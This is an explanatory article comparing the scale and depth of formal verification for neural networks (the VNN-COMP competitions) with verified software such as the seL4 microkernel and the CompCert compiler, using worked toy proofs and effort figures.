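# How the largest formally verified neural networks compare in scale with the largest verified software

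## What counts as a verified program or network, and how size is measured

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or, more recently, a neural network meets a precise written requirement. A proof covers every input to which the requirement applies, while testing checks only a sample. Researchers have produced such proofs for operating-system kernels and compilers, and since 2020 a yearly competition has compared the tools that search for proofs about neural networks.

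The largest results in the two fields differ greatly in raw size. The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, has about 10,000 lines of code. VGG-16, an image classifier and the largest network in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), has 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. That is almost 14,000 times as many parameters as the kernel has lines of code. Yet most specialists regard verifying the kernel as the greater feat. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers' report (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), describes the literature on verifying conventional systems as "wide and successful" and the verification of networks as "an open problem". The raw counts are misleading because the two proofs establish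 different things, and lines of code and parameters are different measures of size.

### A proof about a program

A proof about a program needs the program itself and a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. This C function returns the larger of two integers:

```
int larger(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b) return b;
    return a; }
```

The specification of a function that returns the larger of two integers, a and b, requires the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The proof has two cases. If a is less than b, the function returns b, which is greater than a, at least b, and one of the two. Otherwise, a is at least b, and the function returns a, which meets the same three requirements. These cases cover all 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of 32-bit integers, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion pairs a second.

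Without the third clause, a function that always returned the largest integer the machine can hold would meet the specification, and its proof would be valid. Real specifications carry the same risk on a larger scale. Klein, Andronick and colleagues point out in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that a proof of this kind leaves open whether the specified behaviour is the intended one.

Tests can look thorough and still miss faults. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives the fragment `if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;` and two tests, x = 4 with y = 2 and x = 8 with y = 16, which together execute every line and both branches. The fragment still divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0. Anyone attempting a proof would also run into a fault that the example leaves out. If x is −2,147,483,648 and y is −1, the quotient exceeds the largest signed 32-bit integer by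 one.

Programs of useful size are harder to verify than these fragments, mainly because their parts share data. For example, a kernel keeps lists of running tasks, and its correctness depends on every list staying well formed. The proof must show that no function in the kernel breaks any list, including functions that have nothing to do with lists.

### A proof about a network

A neural network is also a program, but a very regular one. Each unit, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and a learned constant (a bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The most common such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

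Take a network that reads two sensors, x₁ and x₂, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU neurons and produces a score, and an alarm sounds when the score exceeds 0.5:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
score = h1 - h2
```

Suppose the requirement is that the score never falls below −0.5 for any sensor readings. We can start by using the input ranges to bound each value in the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h1 does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. The score therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove the requirement because −1 is below −0.5. The lower bound is loose because it combines h1 = 0, which needs both readings to be zero, with h2 = 1, which needs x₁ to be one, and no input can satisfy both conditions.

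Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. Where x₁ is at least x₂, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Where x₁ is smaller, h2 is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂. Neither score can be negative, so the requirement holds for every reading by a margin of at least 0.5.

α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, works in this way on a far larger scale. It computes bounds using sloping lines instead of fixed ranges, then splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. Splitting makes large problems require a lot of computation, because if n neurons could each be active or inactive, there may be 2ⁿ cases. Only one neuron needed splitting in this example, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative.

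A narrower question is whether the alarm stays on when the sensors read 0.8 and 0.6 and each may be off by 0.1. In that case, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.2 and x₁ − x₂ is between 0 and 0.4, so the score is at least 0.8. The alarm stays on, and the proof needs no split. Verifiers can return answers about very large networks mainly because the questions are this narrow.

"A verified network" is shorthand for a network with a particular property proved, which leaves other questions about that network open. Each instance given to a verifier consists of one network, one property and one time limit. The 2026 competition gave the tools 3,618 instances drawn from 553 networks.

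### Who finds the proof, and what it rests on

The kernel's proof and the alarm network's proof also differ in method, since the first was written in a proof assistant and the second was produced by a verifier. In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL4 or Lean, people or machines write a proof and a small program checks it. Klein and colleagues describe this interactive approach as requiring human creativity but not being limited to particular properties or to state spaces small enough to search. A verifier takes the system and the property as input and runs without a hand-written proof until it proves the property, finds a counterexample or stops without an answer. Verifiers also exist for ordinary programs, and *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth competition among those.

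A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Not every tool in the network competition is sound. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs for a violation, and may report that the property holds if it finds none. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers seldom know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a working counterexample. If no tool finds one, an incorrect report that the property holds goes unnoticed.

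Some benchmarks are designed to catch verifiers that give wrong answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes SoundnessBench, in which every property is false and the designers planted counterexamples that are hard to find, so any claimed proof points to a bug in the verifier. Another benchmark encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, half of them solvable and half not, with the answers known beforehand.

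Even when the method is sound, a proof's conclusion holds only if its trusted base is correct. The trusted base consists of the checker, the compiler, the hardware, the arithmetic and the specification. For the seL4 kernel, *What the Proofs Assume* lists hand-written assembly code, start-up code, the management of memory caches and the hardware. It also lists the consistency of the logic and the correctness of the proof checker, but rates these as far less likely to cause trouble than the rest.

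The trusted base of a network proof is different. It depends heavily on the verifier's own code, because the competition asks for a counterexample when a tool claims a violation but accepts a claimed proof without further evidence. The second-placed tool in 2026, vibecheck, is code that its developers generated with an AI coding assistant over two months. Arithmetic is the other weak point, because many verifiers assume exact real numbers while the network runs in rounded arithmetic. A property proved by a very small margin may therefore fail when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues report a new rule for such cases, under which a counterexample that breaks the output requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points for the tool that found it but no longer counts as evidence against a tool that claimed a proof.

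### Kinds of property

The depth of the property proved varies at least as much as the tools do. Five kinds recur, here in rough order of strength.

| Property | What the proof establishes | Toy example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of run-time errors | The program never divides by zero, overflows or reads outside its memory | `larger` only compares and returns, so it cannot fail |
| Local robustness | The network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated small distance of one given input | The alarm stays on for readings within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.6) |
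| Region property | A required relation between inputs and outputs holds throughout a stated range of meaningful quantities | If both readings are at least 0.6, the score is at least 1.2 |
| Global property | A property holds over the network's whole input domain | The score never falls below −0.5 |
| Functional correctness | The program does exactly what its full specification says, for every input | `larger` returns the larger number |

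One network can be checked for several of these properties. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much service life an aircraft component has left. Some of their properties require robustness around a recorded measurement when between 2 and 16 inputs are shifted by 5 to 40 per cent. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when inputs shift. A further set consists of region properties, written as if-then rules that require the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

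The order is only partial, however, because only some of the steps are implications. A full functional correctness proof also excludes run-time errors, and seL4's *What the Proof Implies* gives buffer overflows, null pointers and arithmetic exceptions as examples. A relation that holds over the whole input domain also holds on any part of it.

Elsewhere the ranking fails, because a property has a relation as well as a range, and a property with a wide range can have a trivial relation. For example, the alarm network has the global property that its score never falls below −0.5, but it is not robust at (0.26, 0.26). The score there is 0.52, so the alarm is on, but if both readings drop by 0.1, the score falls to 0.32 and the alarm turns off. The competition also includes a family of artificial networks whose properties cover the entire input square but only compare the output with a randomly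 chosen number.

Absence of run-time errors is also hard to rank. It is the weakest program property on the list, but it holds for every input, while local robustness covers only inputs near a chosen one. For a large C program, it can matter far more than robustness around one photograph. For a plain ReLU network, it is nearly trivial, because additions, multiplications and comparisons can cause few crashes.

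A proof of functional correctness may not settle whether a kernel leaks information through covert channels. Klein and colleagues warn that their model of the kernel may be too coarse for this, and the seL4 team later proved confidentiality separately. Functional correctness also requires a full specification, which doesn't exist for an image classifier because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a cat. This is partly why verifiers of image networks check robustness instead.

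### Measures of size

Lines of code measure how much a programmer wrote but not how tightly the parts of the program depend on one another. Microkernels are short because their designers move everything they can out of the kernel, and the code that remains is unusually interdependent. A line count can also include unverified code. The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, of which 7,500 were verified, according to *Proof Statistics* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

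For networks, the nearest equivalent is the number of neurons, since a verifier may have to split into two cases at each ReLU neuron. The networks in the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark have 300 neurons each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. The neuron count does not reflect how many neurons the bounds settle without a split, which depends on the property as much as on the network.

People usually quote a network's parameter count, which determines how much arithmetic one pass through the network takes but is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The artificial networks mentioned above have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Many of those parameters are zero, because the designer stacked several separate computations into a single fully connected network so that more tools could read it.

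The effective input dimension, the number of inputs that may vary in the property, partly corrects for this. Ladner and colleagues give it for every benchmark, including 2 for the artificial networks, 5 for ACAS Xu and about 150,000 for VGG-16. The VGG-16 figure is an upper end. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the properties for that network range from changing a single pixel value to changing all 150,528, so it yields both very easy and very hard instances. The effective input dimension also doesn't measure how far each input may move.

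Other measures, starting with lines of proof, describe the verification work itself. In retrospective studies of the seL4 proofs, Klein and colleagues found that the person-weeks spent on a proof rose linearly with its length. They also found that the specification of each kernel operation grew in proportion to its code, and that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proves. Together, these results suggest that doubling a program's size could quadruple the effort, though Klein and colleagues caution that the three studies did not measure quite the same objects. A wider study of about 200 Isabelle proof collections found this quadratic relationship between statement size and proof length in only about 50, with software proofs prominent among the best fits.

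The kernel's specification grew along with its 10,000 lines of code, but a neural network's specification need not grow with its number of parameters. The requirement that a classifier give the same answer for all small changes to one photograph takes one sentence to state, whether the network has a thousand parameters or 138 million.

Measuring effort in person-years mixes time spent proving with time spent learning how to prove. The seL4 group estimated that its whole project, including the kernel's design, took about 25 person-years and that it could repeat the work in under 10. Lines of proof are also an imperfect measure, since better automation shortens a proof without weakening the result.

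The effort of verifying a network is usually measured in machine time. The competition allows most benchmarks six hours in total, which leaves each of the 18 VGG-16 instances about twenty minutes on average. This measure omits the years of research behind the verifier. It also omits training, which can make a network easier to verify, and one benchmark includes networks trained by two such methods. Unlike a kernel proof, which covers every future input, a robustness proof covers one photograph, so each new photograph needs another run.

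Comparing a kernel with a network requires five facts about each: its size, the property proved, the share of possible inputs covered by the proof, the effort in people and machines, and the trusted base. The share of inputs is the hardest to picture. The robustness proof for the alarm covers a box 0.2 wide in each direction, which is 4 per cent of all possible readings. A box of the same width in 150,528 dimensions covers less than one part in 10 to the power of 105,000. Most of that space is visual noise that no camera would record, so the fraction exaggerates the practical gap, but even the widest such proof about a photograph covers only images very close to that photograph.

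## The seL4 kernel

Most operating systems keep their device drivers, file systems and network code in the kernel, where a bug in any of them can affect the whole system. A microkernel runs them as ordinary programs, each confined to its own memory. Gernot Heiser (2026), one of seL4's designers, estimates that a conventional kernel is about a thousand times the size of a microkernel.

Programs on seL4 need a capability for nearly everything they do. A capability is a token that identifies a kernel object, such as a thread or a region of memory, and its holder's rights over that object. seL4 has only six system calls, or requests that programs can make to the kernel, and five of them require a capability. The sixth, yield, lets a thread give up the processor. As Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) point out in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, programs use these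 calls to perform the operations of every type of kernel object, so the interface includes more than six operations.

The team wrote seL4 from scratch with the proof in mind. The verified kernel uses a single processor core and keeps interrupts off while it runs, except at a few chosen points, so the proof doesn't have to cover two pieces of kernel code running at once. User programs decide how to allocate memory, including the memory the kernel uses, which leaves the allocation policy out of the proof. The programmers also gave up parts of C, including `goto` and calls through function pointers. A UCLA project in the 1970s had also simplified its kernel to make it easier to verify, and the result was ten times slower. seL4 runs about as fast as other kernels in its family. Because seL4 was written to be verified, it is much weaker evidence about whether 10,000 lines of existing code could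 be verified.

### Refinement on one system call

The 2009 proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each operation does. The executable model defines how each operation works, with specific data structures and algorithms. A tool generated this model from a prototype written in Haskell. The third description is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand from the prototype for speed. The team read this code into Isabelle using a precise model of what C programs mean.

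Yield shows how the three differ. When a thread yields, the kernel must choose which thread runs next.

| Description | Size in 2009 | How it chooses the next thread |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | Any thread that can run, or the idle thread |
| Executable model | 13,000 lines of Isabelle | Search the queues from the highest priority down, drop any thread that cannot run, and take the first that can. If there is none, take the idle thread |
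| C code | 8,700 lines of C | The same search, over data structures in memory |

One description of a system refines another if it allows only behaviour that the other also allows. Suppose threads A and B have priority 5, thread C has priority 3, and all three can run. Thread D has priority 7 and is still in its queue, but it is waiting for a message. A yields, which leaves B at the head of the priority-5 queue. The executable model starts at priority 7, removes D from the queue because it cannot run, moves down to priority 5 and switches to B. The abstract specification allows a switch to A, B, C or the idle thread, so B is acceptable.

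The proof has to establish this for every possible arrangement of threads. It uses a relation R between abstract and concrete states, which here requires, among other things, that both agree on which threads can run. The abstract state has no queues, so dropping D from one changes nothing there. With σ for an abstract state and s for a concrete one, the requirement is:

```
For every concrete step s → s′, and every σ with R(σ, s),
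there is an abstract step σ → σ′ with R(σ′, s′).
```

If this holds for every kind of step, then no sequence of steps can take the concrete kernel outside what the abstract one allows. Klein and colleagues proved this between the executable model and the abstract specification, and, with some variation in technique, between the C code and the executable model. Refinement is transitive, so the C code refines the abstract specification. They modelled user programs as able to make arbitrary changes to any memory they can access, which covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

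Proving invariants, the facts that every kernel operation must preserve, took 80 per cent of the effort in the first refinement proof. The step-by-step correspondence took the other 20 per cent. The team proved about 80 invariants on the executable model. For example, the search through the queues is safe only if every entry points to a real thread, and each thread must sit in the queue that matches its priority. The kernel function `setPriority` could break the second condition if it recorded a thread's new priority without moving the thread. A later attempt to remove that thread would then operate on the wrong queue. The published C code therefore first takes a queued thread out of its old queue, then puts it in the new one if it can run.

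The scheduler also shows that a true theorem can guarantee very little. A kernel that always switched to the idle thread would satisfy the abstract specification of scheduling, but no program would ever run. The executable model, which the C code also refines, rules this out, so readers must consult the longer of the two specifications to learn whether threads get their turn. The abstract specification was deliberately loose to leave the choice of scheduling policy open, but this later added more than a person-year to the team's work on confidentiality.

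### The size and cost of the 2009 proof

The seL4 team completed the proof on 29 July 2009, when it removed the last "sorry", the word that marks a step assumed without proof in Isabelle. The proof covered about 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It left out the 1,200 lines that start the kernel and a further 600 lines of assembly.

The proof came to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 3,500 printed pages by Trustworthy Systems' estimate. That is 23 lines of proof per line of C in the kernel, or 27 per line of verified C. The second ratio is fairer because the proof doesn't cover the other 1,200 lines. However, the 200,000 lines include general libraries and tool-generated proofs. The two refinement proofs had 110,000 and 55,000 lines, which together make 22 per line of verified C. The abstract specification is about two-thirds as long as the verified C, so anyone relying on the theorem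 has 4,900 lines to read and agree with.

During the first refinement proof, the team made about 500 changes to the two specifications, roughly half of them to correct errors in design or algorithms. They also found 160 bugs in the C code, many of which could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Student projects and other early uses of the kernel uncovered 16 of these before the C proof began in earnest, and the proof uncovered the other 144. One bug involved an interrupt controller that returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the kernel checked for that value, but one place checked for zero. Nobody ran a full test campaign for comparison, so these counts don't show how many of the bugs testing could have found.

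Published totals for the effort run from 11 to 25 person-years, and they are consistent once it is clear what each one includes.

| Person-years | What the total includes | Published cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 | The proof about seL4 itself | Under $350, for 12 |
| 20.5 | Also 9 for tools, libraries and proof frameworks, and 0.5 for specifications | None |
| 22.7 | Also 2.2 for designing and building the kernel | $362 |
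| About 25 | All parts of the project, including exploratory work and models that the proof did not use | About $700 |
| 8 (estimate) | Building and verifying a similar new kernel | $127 |

The 11 person-years consist of 8 for the first refinement and 3 for the second. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives the figures of 12 person-years, or 25 with exploratory work, and the costs of $350 and $700. The other costs come from Klein and colleagues (2014).

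Klein's cost per line is almost twice the 2014 figure, mostly because the two calculations assume different prices for a year's work. Klein's figure is $28 per line for each of its 25 person-years, and the 2014 figure is $16 for each of its 22.7. Person-years are the safer unit because they don't depend on that assumption. The proof alone took about 1.5 person-years per thousand verified lines, and the whole project took about 3.3.

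The cost of verifying seL4 is usually compared with the cost of certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. An industry rule of thumb puts certification at the scheme's second-highest level at $1,000 per line. (The 2009 paper on seL4 gave $10,000, which Klein and colleagues later called "an embarrassing typo".) By this estimate, a full proof is cheaper than a weaker certificate, but Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair", because the scheme mostly concerns security properties and includes much besides verification. A standard cost model estimates that ordinary development of a kernel this size, with no assurance, would take 4 person-years, compared with 22.7 for seL4.

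The cost of a second kernel is less certain. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) estimated about $200 per line, close to the cost of comparable unverified software. Klein also co-authored that paper, but his other 2014 paper gives $127, and his earlier one about $230. All three figures are forecasts by people with a stake in the method, and Potts worked for General Dynamics, which was building products on such kernels. Heiser was more cautious in 2026, when he thought that only highly reusable software could justify the effort. seL4 qualifies, since the same kernel now runs in drones and in mass-produced electric cars.

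### How effort grows with size

Ten thousand lines is small for software, so it matters how the effort of verification grows with a program's size. The retrospective studies of seL4 suggested that it grows with the square of the size, though the data supporting this are strong in some places and weak in others.

To compare the size of the specifications with the size of the code, Klein and colleagues counted, for each kernel operation, the lines of C along its path and the matching lines in the two specifications. The line counts for the executable model and the C had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. They also tried function points, an industry measure of how much a program does, counted from the user manual. These correlated with the C line counts at only 0.19, so someone with only the manual would have had little basis for estimating the size of the code.

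The comparison of proof length with effort covers six proofs and three specifications. Length accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in person-weeks among them. In a separate analysis of 24 contributions by individual people, the figure was 93 per cent, but the number of weeks per line was markedly different. Longer proofs therefore tend to take more effort, but the weeks per line measured on one set of proofs may not apply to another.

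The quadratic result concerns individual lemmas, the intermediate theorems in a large proof. In six Isabelle projects, four of them parts of seL4, Klein and colleagues compared the number of distinct definitions in each lemma's statement with the number of lines in its proof. In the proof of the abstract specification's invariants, the square of the number of definitions explained 94 per cent of the variation in proof length. The constant differed widely between projects, and in most of them the fit was much weaker until the researchers stopped counting definitions that a lemma's proof never used. That correction is reasonable for studying existing proofs, but a planner cannot make it exactly before the proof exists. Klein and colleagues suggest that an expert could approximate it.

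If the square law held for whole programs, verifying a program of size n in one piece would take n² units of effort, and verifying it as four independent parts would take 4 × (n/4)², a quarter as much. Heiser, who makes this calculation, calls it highly optimistic because the parts need their own specifications. Microkernels also have little internal structure to divide, so Klein expects application code to be easier to verify per line than seL4.

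Changes to the kernel give a rough test of whether proof effort grows with the square of program size. Adding interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces increased the Haskell prototype by 37 per cent and changed another 12 per cent of it. If effort grew with the square of size, this would have required 88 per cent of the earlier proof effort, but the team needed only 32 per cent, or 1.5 to 2 person-years. A new kind of capability for replying to messages touched less than 5 per cent of the code but took a person-year, 17 per cent of the original effort, because it broke assumptions on which many invariants depended. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that effort depends more on how many existing invariants a change disturbs than on how many lines it touches. A new system call that only bundled existing ones took a day to build and less than a week to verify.

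### From 200,000 lines to 1.3 million

The proof has grown much faster than the kernel. It reached 480,000 lines in 2014 and over 600,000 in 2017, and the seL4 Foundation now reports 1.3 million in its *Fact Sheet*. The kernel grew to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines, so the ratio of proof to code has risen from 23 to between 108 and 130. The later lines of proof cover more properties and prove them again for different processors, so the higher ratio doesn't mean that a line of kernel code has become five times harder to verify.

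Integrity took the least effort to add, at 7.4 person-months. It means that no program can change data without authority to write to it. Availability, which means that no program can take away another's resources without authority, follows partly from integrity. Refinement preserves properties of this kind, so the team proved integrity for the abstract specification and obtained it for the C code with no further effort. They estimate that working on the C directly would have taken ten times the effort.

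Confidentiality, which means that a program cannot read another's data or infer anything about it without authority, was harder to prove. Refinement alone does not preserve this property. For example, if the specification allows any runnable thread to go next after a yield, a kernel that chose the thread according to a secret bit would satisfy the specification while leaking the secret. The team spent 18.5 person-months removing such choices from the abstract specification and repairing the existing proofs, and 20.4 more on confidentiality itself. They also had to change the scheduler, because its decisions passed information between parts of the system that should have been separate.

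The 2009 theorem was about seL4's C code, so a compiler bug could have made the compiled kernel violate it. In about 2 person-years, researchers built tools that prove automatically that the compiled kernel behaves as the C proof assumes. Work on setting up systems correctly took another 2 person-years, and a hand-optimised route for common messages took 0.4. By 2014 the whole project, including the kernel itself, had taken about 31 person-years.

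Support for different processors accounts for much of the rest. In July 2025 the project's proof repository, L4.verified, held five versions of the proof that links the C code to the executable model. If each were as long as the original, which took 55,000 lines, those five alone would total 275,000 lines. The following table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, a list from before the summer of 2026, with results announced since.

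| Kernel version | C code correct | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, completed in 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, optimised message route in progress | Yes | Sources differ |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes, completed in 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
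| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes, without the optimised message route | Not listed | Not listed |

The mixed-criticality kernel gives each task a strict limit on processor time, so a car's control loop can share a processor with less important work. Heiser's example is a network driver that may run for 2 microseconds in every 10. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* calls mixed-criticality support the kernel's largest new feature, with wide-ranging changes to the code. Proofcraft, founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the mixed-criticality kernel's functional correctness proof for RISC-V in 2026 and is adapting it to 64-bit Arm. The company also finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm that summer.

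The binary proof is the least settled part of seL4's verification. Trustworthy Systems (2023) counted both 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V as having a full chain of proof down to machine code. A few months earlier, according to minutes published by the seL4 Foundation (2023), members of its technical committee had discussed how to preserve the last release on which the binary proof still passed, and one argued that the proof could no longer be allowed to delay new releases. The later list of verified configurations gives binary correctness for only one board, a 32-bit Arm system. Whether the compiler can be left out of the trusted base therefore depends on the release and processor.

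### What the proofs leave out

The proofs assume that the assembly, start-up code, cache management and hardware are correct. No verified configuration covers more than one processor core or the hardware that controls which memory a device can access. The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing, so one program might still learn about another by measuring how long operations take. The theorem also applies only between groups of threads that the system's designer has assigned to separate scheduling domains.

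Parts of the trusted base have failed in practice. In July 2026 the developers fixed a flaw, which they rated critical, that let a program crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm, including verified versions. A program with the right capabilities could unmap a piece of memory, keep its old capability, and then ask the kernel to clean the processor's cache for that memory. The kernel didn't check that the memory was still mapped. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), every earlier version had the flaw, although the standard frameworks for building systems on seL4 do not give components the capabilities needed to exploit it. Klein and colleagues had written in 2010 that the proof assumes cache operations do not affect the program's memory, and that this holds only if the kernel uses them correctly.

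The same release fixed an error in the code that switches between threads, which the proofs also assume to be correct. The error let one thread overwrite another's register. The release also fixed a vulnerability in an unverified version for Intel processors that let a malicious virtual machine and its manager run their own code inside the kernel. Version 17 followed within months, after an audit of code outside the proofs. Anthropic, an AI company, had reported several of the faults fixed in that version.

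The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, even in verified configurations. This is the project's own account, and the comparison is imperfect because the unverified code includes the assembly and hardware handling that are hardest to get right. But the same team wrote much of both kinds of code, and the same users have run both for over a decade, so it is a better comparison than one with another team's kernel.

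## The CompCert and CakeML compilers

The 2009 proof of seL4 did not cover the compiler, the program that translates C code into machine instructions. Compilers have bugs, and the worst cause miscompilation, in which a correct program is turned into wrong instructions without any warning. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps never do this. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at Inria, the French national computer science institute, first released it in 2008. CakeML, a later project by another group, has a verified compiler for a different language, and its developers have used that compiler to compile itself inside a proof assistant.

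### CompCert's theorem

The theorem compares the behaviour of two programs. A behaviour consists of the program's inputs and outputs, together with whether it finishes, runs forever or stops with a run-time error. In the notation of Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), S is the source program, C is the compiled program, and S ⇓ B means that S can run with behaviour B. The theorem is:

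```
If Comp(S) = OK(C), and S can never go wrong,
then for every behaviour B:  C ⇓ B  implies  S ⇓ B.
```

Whenever compilation succeeds, the compiled program does only what the source program allows, which is the same idea as refinement in the seL4 proof. Suppose a C program adds the results of two functions, where the first prints "f" and the second prints "g". The C standard doesn't fix which function runs first, so the source program may print either "fg" or "gf". CompCert calls the second function first, as Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) explain in *CompCert*, so the compiled program prints only "gf".

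The first condition in the formula lets the compiler give up. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, though it would be useless. The second condition excludes programs with run-time errors. If a program writes to the third element of a two-element array, the compiled code may overwrite the current function's return address, and CompCert guarantees nothing about what happens next. To rely on the theorem, users must therefore separately establish that the source program has no run-time errors.

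Any specification that all of S's behaviours satisfy also holds for C, so a proof about source code carries over to the compiled code. But seL4's developers chose not to use CompCert for this. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes Gernot Heiser's explanation that CompCert uses a different logic from seL4's Isabelle proofs, and that the two may make different assumptions about what C programs mean. The seL4 team instead checks the output of GCC, an ordinary compiler.

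### One proof for every program

The theorem holds for every source program S, and there are infinitely many of them. The seL4 proof covers one program and all its inputs, while CompCert's covers every program it can compile and all the inputs to each one. Induction makes this possible. The first published compiler proof, from 1967, was for arithmetic expressions, and Blazy (2023), one of CompCert's developers, still introduces the subject to students with a toy compiler for expressions. A compiler for sums needs only two rules:

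```
compile(n)      =  push n
compile(a + b)  =  compile(a); compile(b); add
```

Here n is a number, and a and b are any two expressions. The instruction `push` puts a number on top of a stack, and `add` replaces the top two numbers with their sum. For (2 + 3) + 4, the compiler produces `push 2`, `push 3`, `add`, `push 4`, `add`, which leaves 9 on the stack.

The claim to prove is that the compiled code for any expression puts its value on top of the stack and leaves everything below unchanged. For a single number, `push` does this. For a sum a + b, assume the claim holds for a and b. The code for a puts its value on the stack, the code for b puts its value above that without disturbing it, and `add` replaces both with their sum. These two cases cover every expression, since each consists of numbers joined by finitely many additions.

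The length of a compiler correctness proof depends on how many kinds of construct the language has and how they interact. Leroy gave two examples in a reply to a blog post by John Regehr, a compiler researcher. Inlining, which replaces a call to a function with the function's own code, changes a program's shape considerably, but it has few special cases, so one general invariant was enough. Supporting 64-bit integers sounds like a smaller change, but Leroy described it as "really painful" because it added new cases everywhere, from the definition of C to the choice of registers. Similarly, a small change to the seL4 kernel disturbed many invariants.

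### Proving a single pass

CompCert translates a program in a series of small passes, each making one kind of change. The listing published with version 3.16 (CompCert, 2025) has 20 passes, each with its own correctness proof. The output of one pass is the input of the next, so the individual theorems combine into one for the whole compiler.

Register allocation shows how such a proof works. Earlier passes produce code that stores values in an unlimited supply of temporaries. A processor has few registers, so this pass must assign each temporary to a register, or to slower memory when the registers run out. The following function takes two inputs, a and b, which start in R1 and R2. Its five temporaries fit into these two registers.

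| Step | Before the pass | Temporaries needed later | After the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t1 = a + b | a, t1 | R2 = R1 + R2 |
| 2 | t2 = t1 × 2 | a, t2 | R2 = R2 × 2 |
| 3 | t3 = a + t2 | t3 | R1 = R1 + R2 |
| 4 | return t3 | none | return R1 |

If a is 3 and b is 4, both versions return 17. To prove that they always agree, we need a relation between the states of the two programs, as in the seL4 proof. The obvious choice is to require every temporary to equal the register assigned to it, but this fails after step 1, when b is still 4 and its register, R2, already holds 7. The difference is harmless because no later step reads b. Leroy's relation therefore covers only live temporaries, the ones that the program may still read:

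```
R(r) = R′(φ(r))   for every temporary r that is live at this point
```

R(r) is the value of the temporary r in the original program, φ(r) is the register assigned to it, and R′ gives the values of the registers. The relation also requires both programs to be at the same step with the same memory contents.

The proof then shows that if the relation holds before a step of the original program, the compiled program has a matching step, with the same input and output, after which the relation holds again. Leroy calls this a simulation diagram. Before step 2, for example, R1 holds a and R2 holds t1. The original program sets t2 to twice t1, while the compiled one doubles R2, so R2 now holds t2. R1 still holds a, because a and t2 have different registers. The same argument works for any arithmetic instruction whose result doesn't overwrite the register of another live temporary. The 2009 version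 of this pass had eight kinds of instruction, and a proof with one case for each covers functions of any length.

This argument starts from a step of the source program and finds a matching step in the compiled one, whereas seL4's refinement proof works in the opposite direction. Leroy could use the easier direction because the source and target languages are both deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour. The compiled program has only one possible behaviour, so it is enough to show that this behaviour matches the source program's.

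### Checking the output instead

The simulation proof assumes that the register assignment avoids conflicts. Finding a good assignment is difficult, and the standard algorithm is hard to prove correct. Leroy used unverified code to find the assignment and proved the correctness of a small program that checks it. In the example, a must not share a register with b, t1 or t2, so the checker compares three pairs. The checker also confirms that whole numbers and floating-point numbers go into the right type of register. If any check fails, compilation stops.

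This method is called translation validation. The checking program, or validator, compares the source code with the compiled code each time the compiler runs, and someone must prove the following about it:

```
If Validate(S, C) = true, then C behaves as S allows.
```

An unverified translator followed by a verified validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified translator. However, no validator can recognise every correct translation, so it sometimes rejects good code. In version 2.0, released in 2013, CompCert's developers replaced the register allocator with one that also relies on validation.

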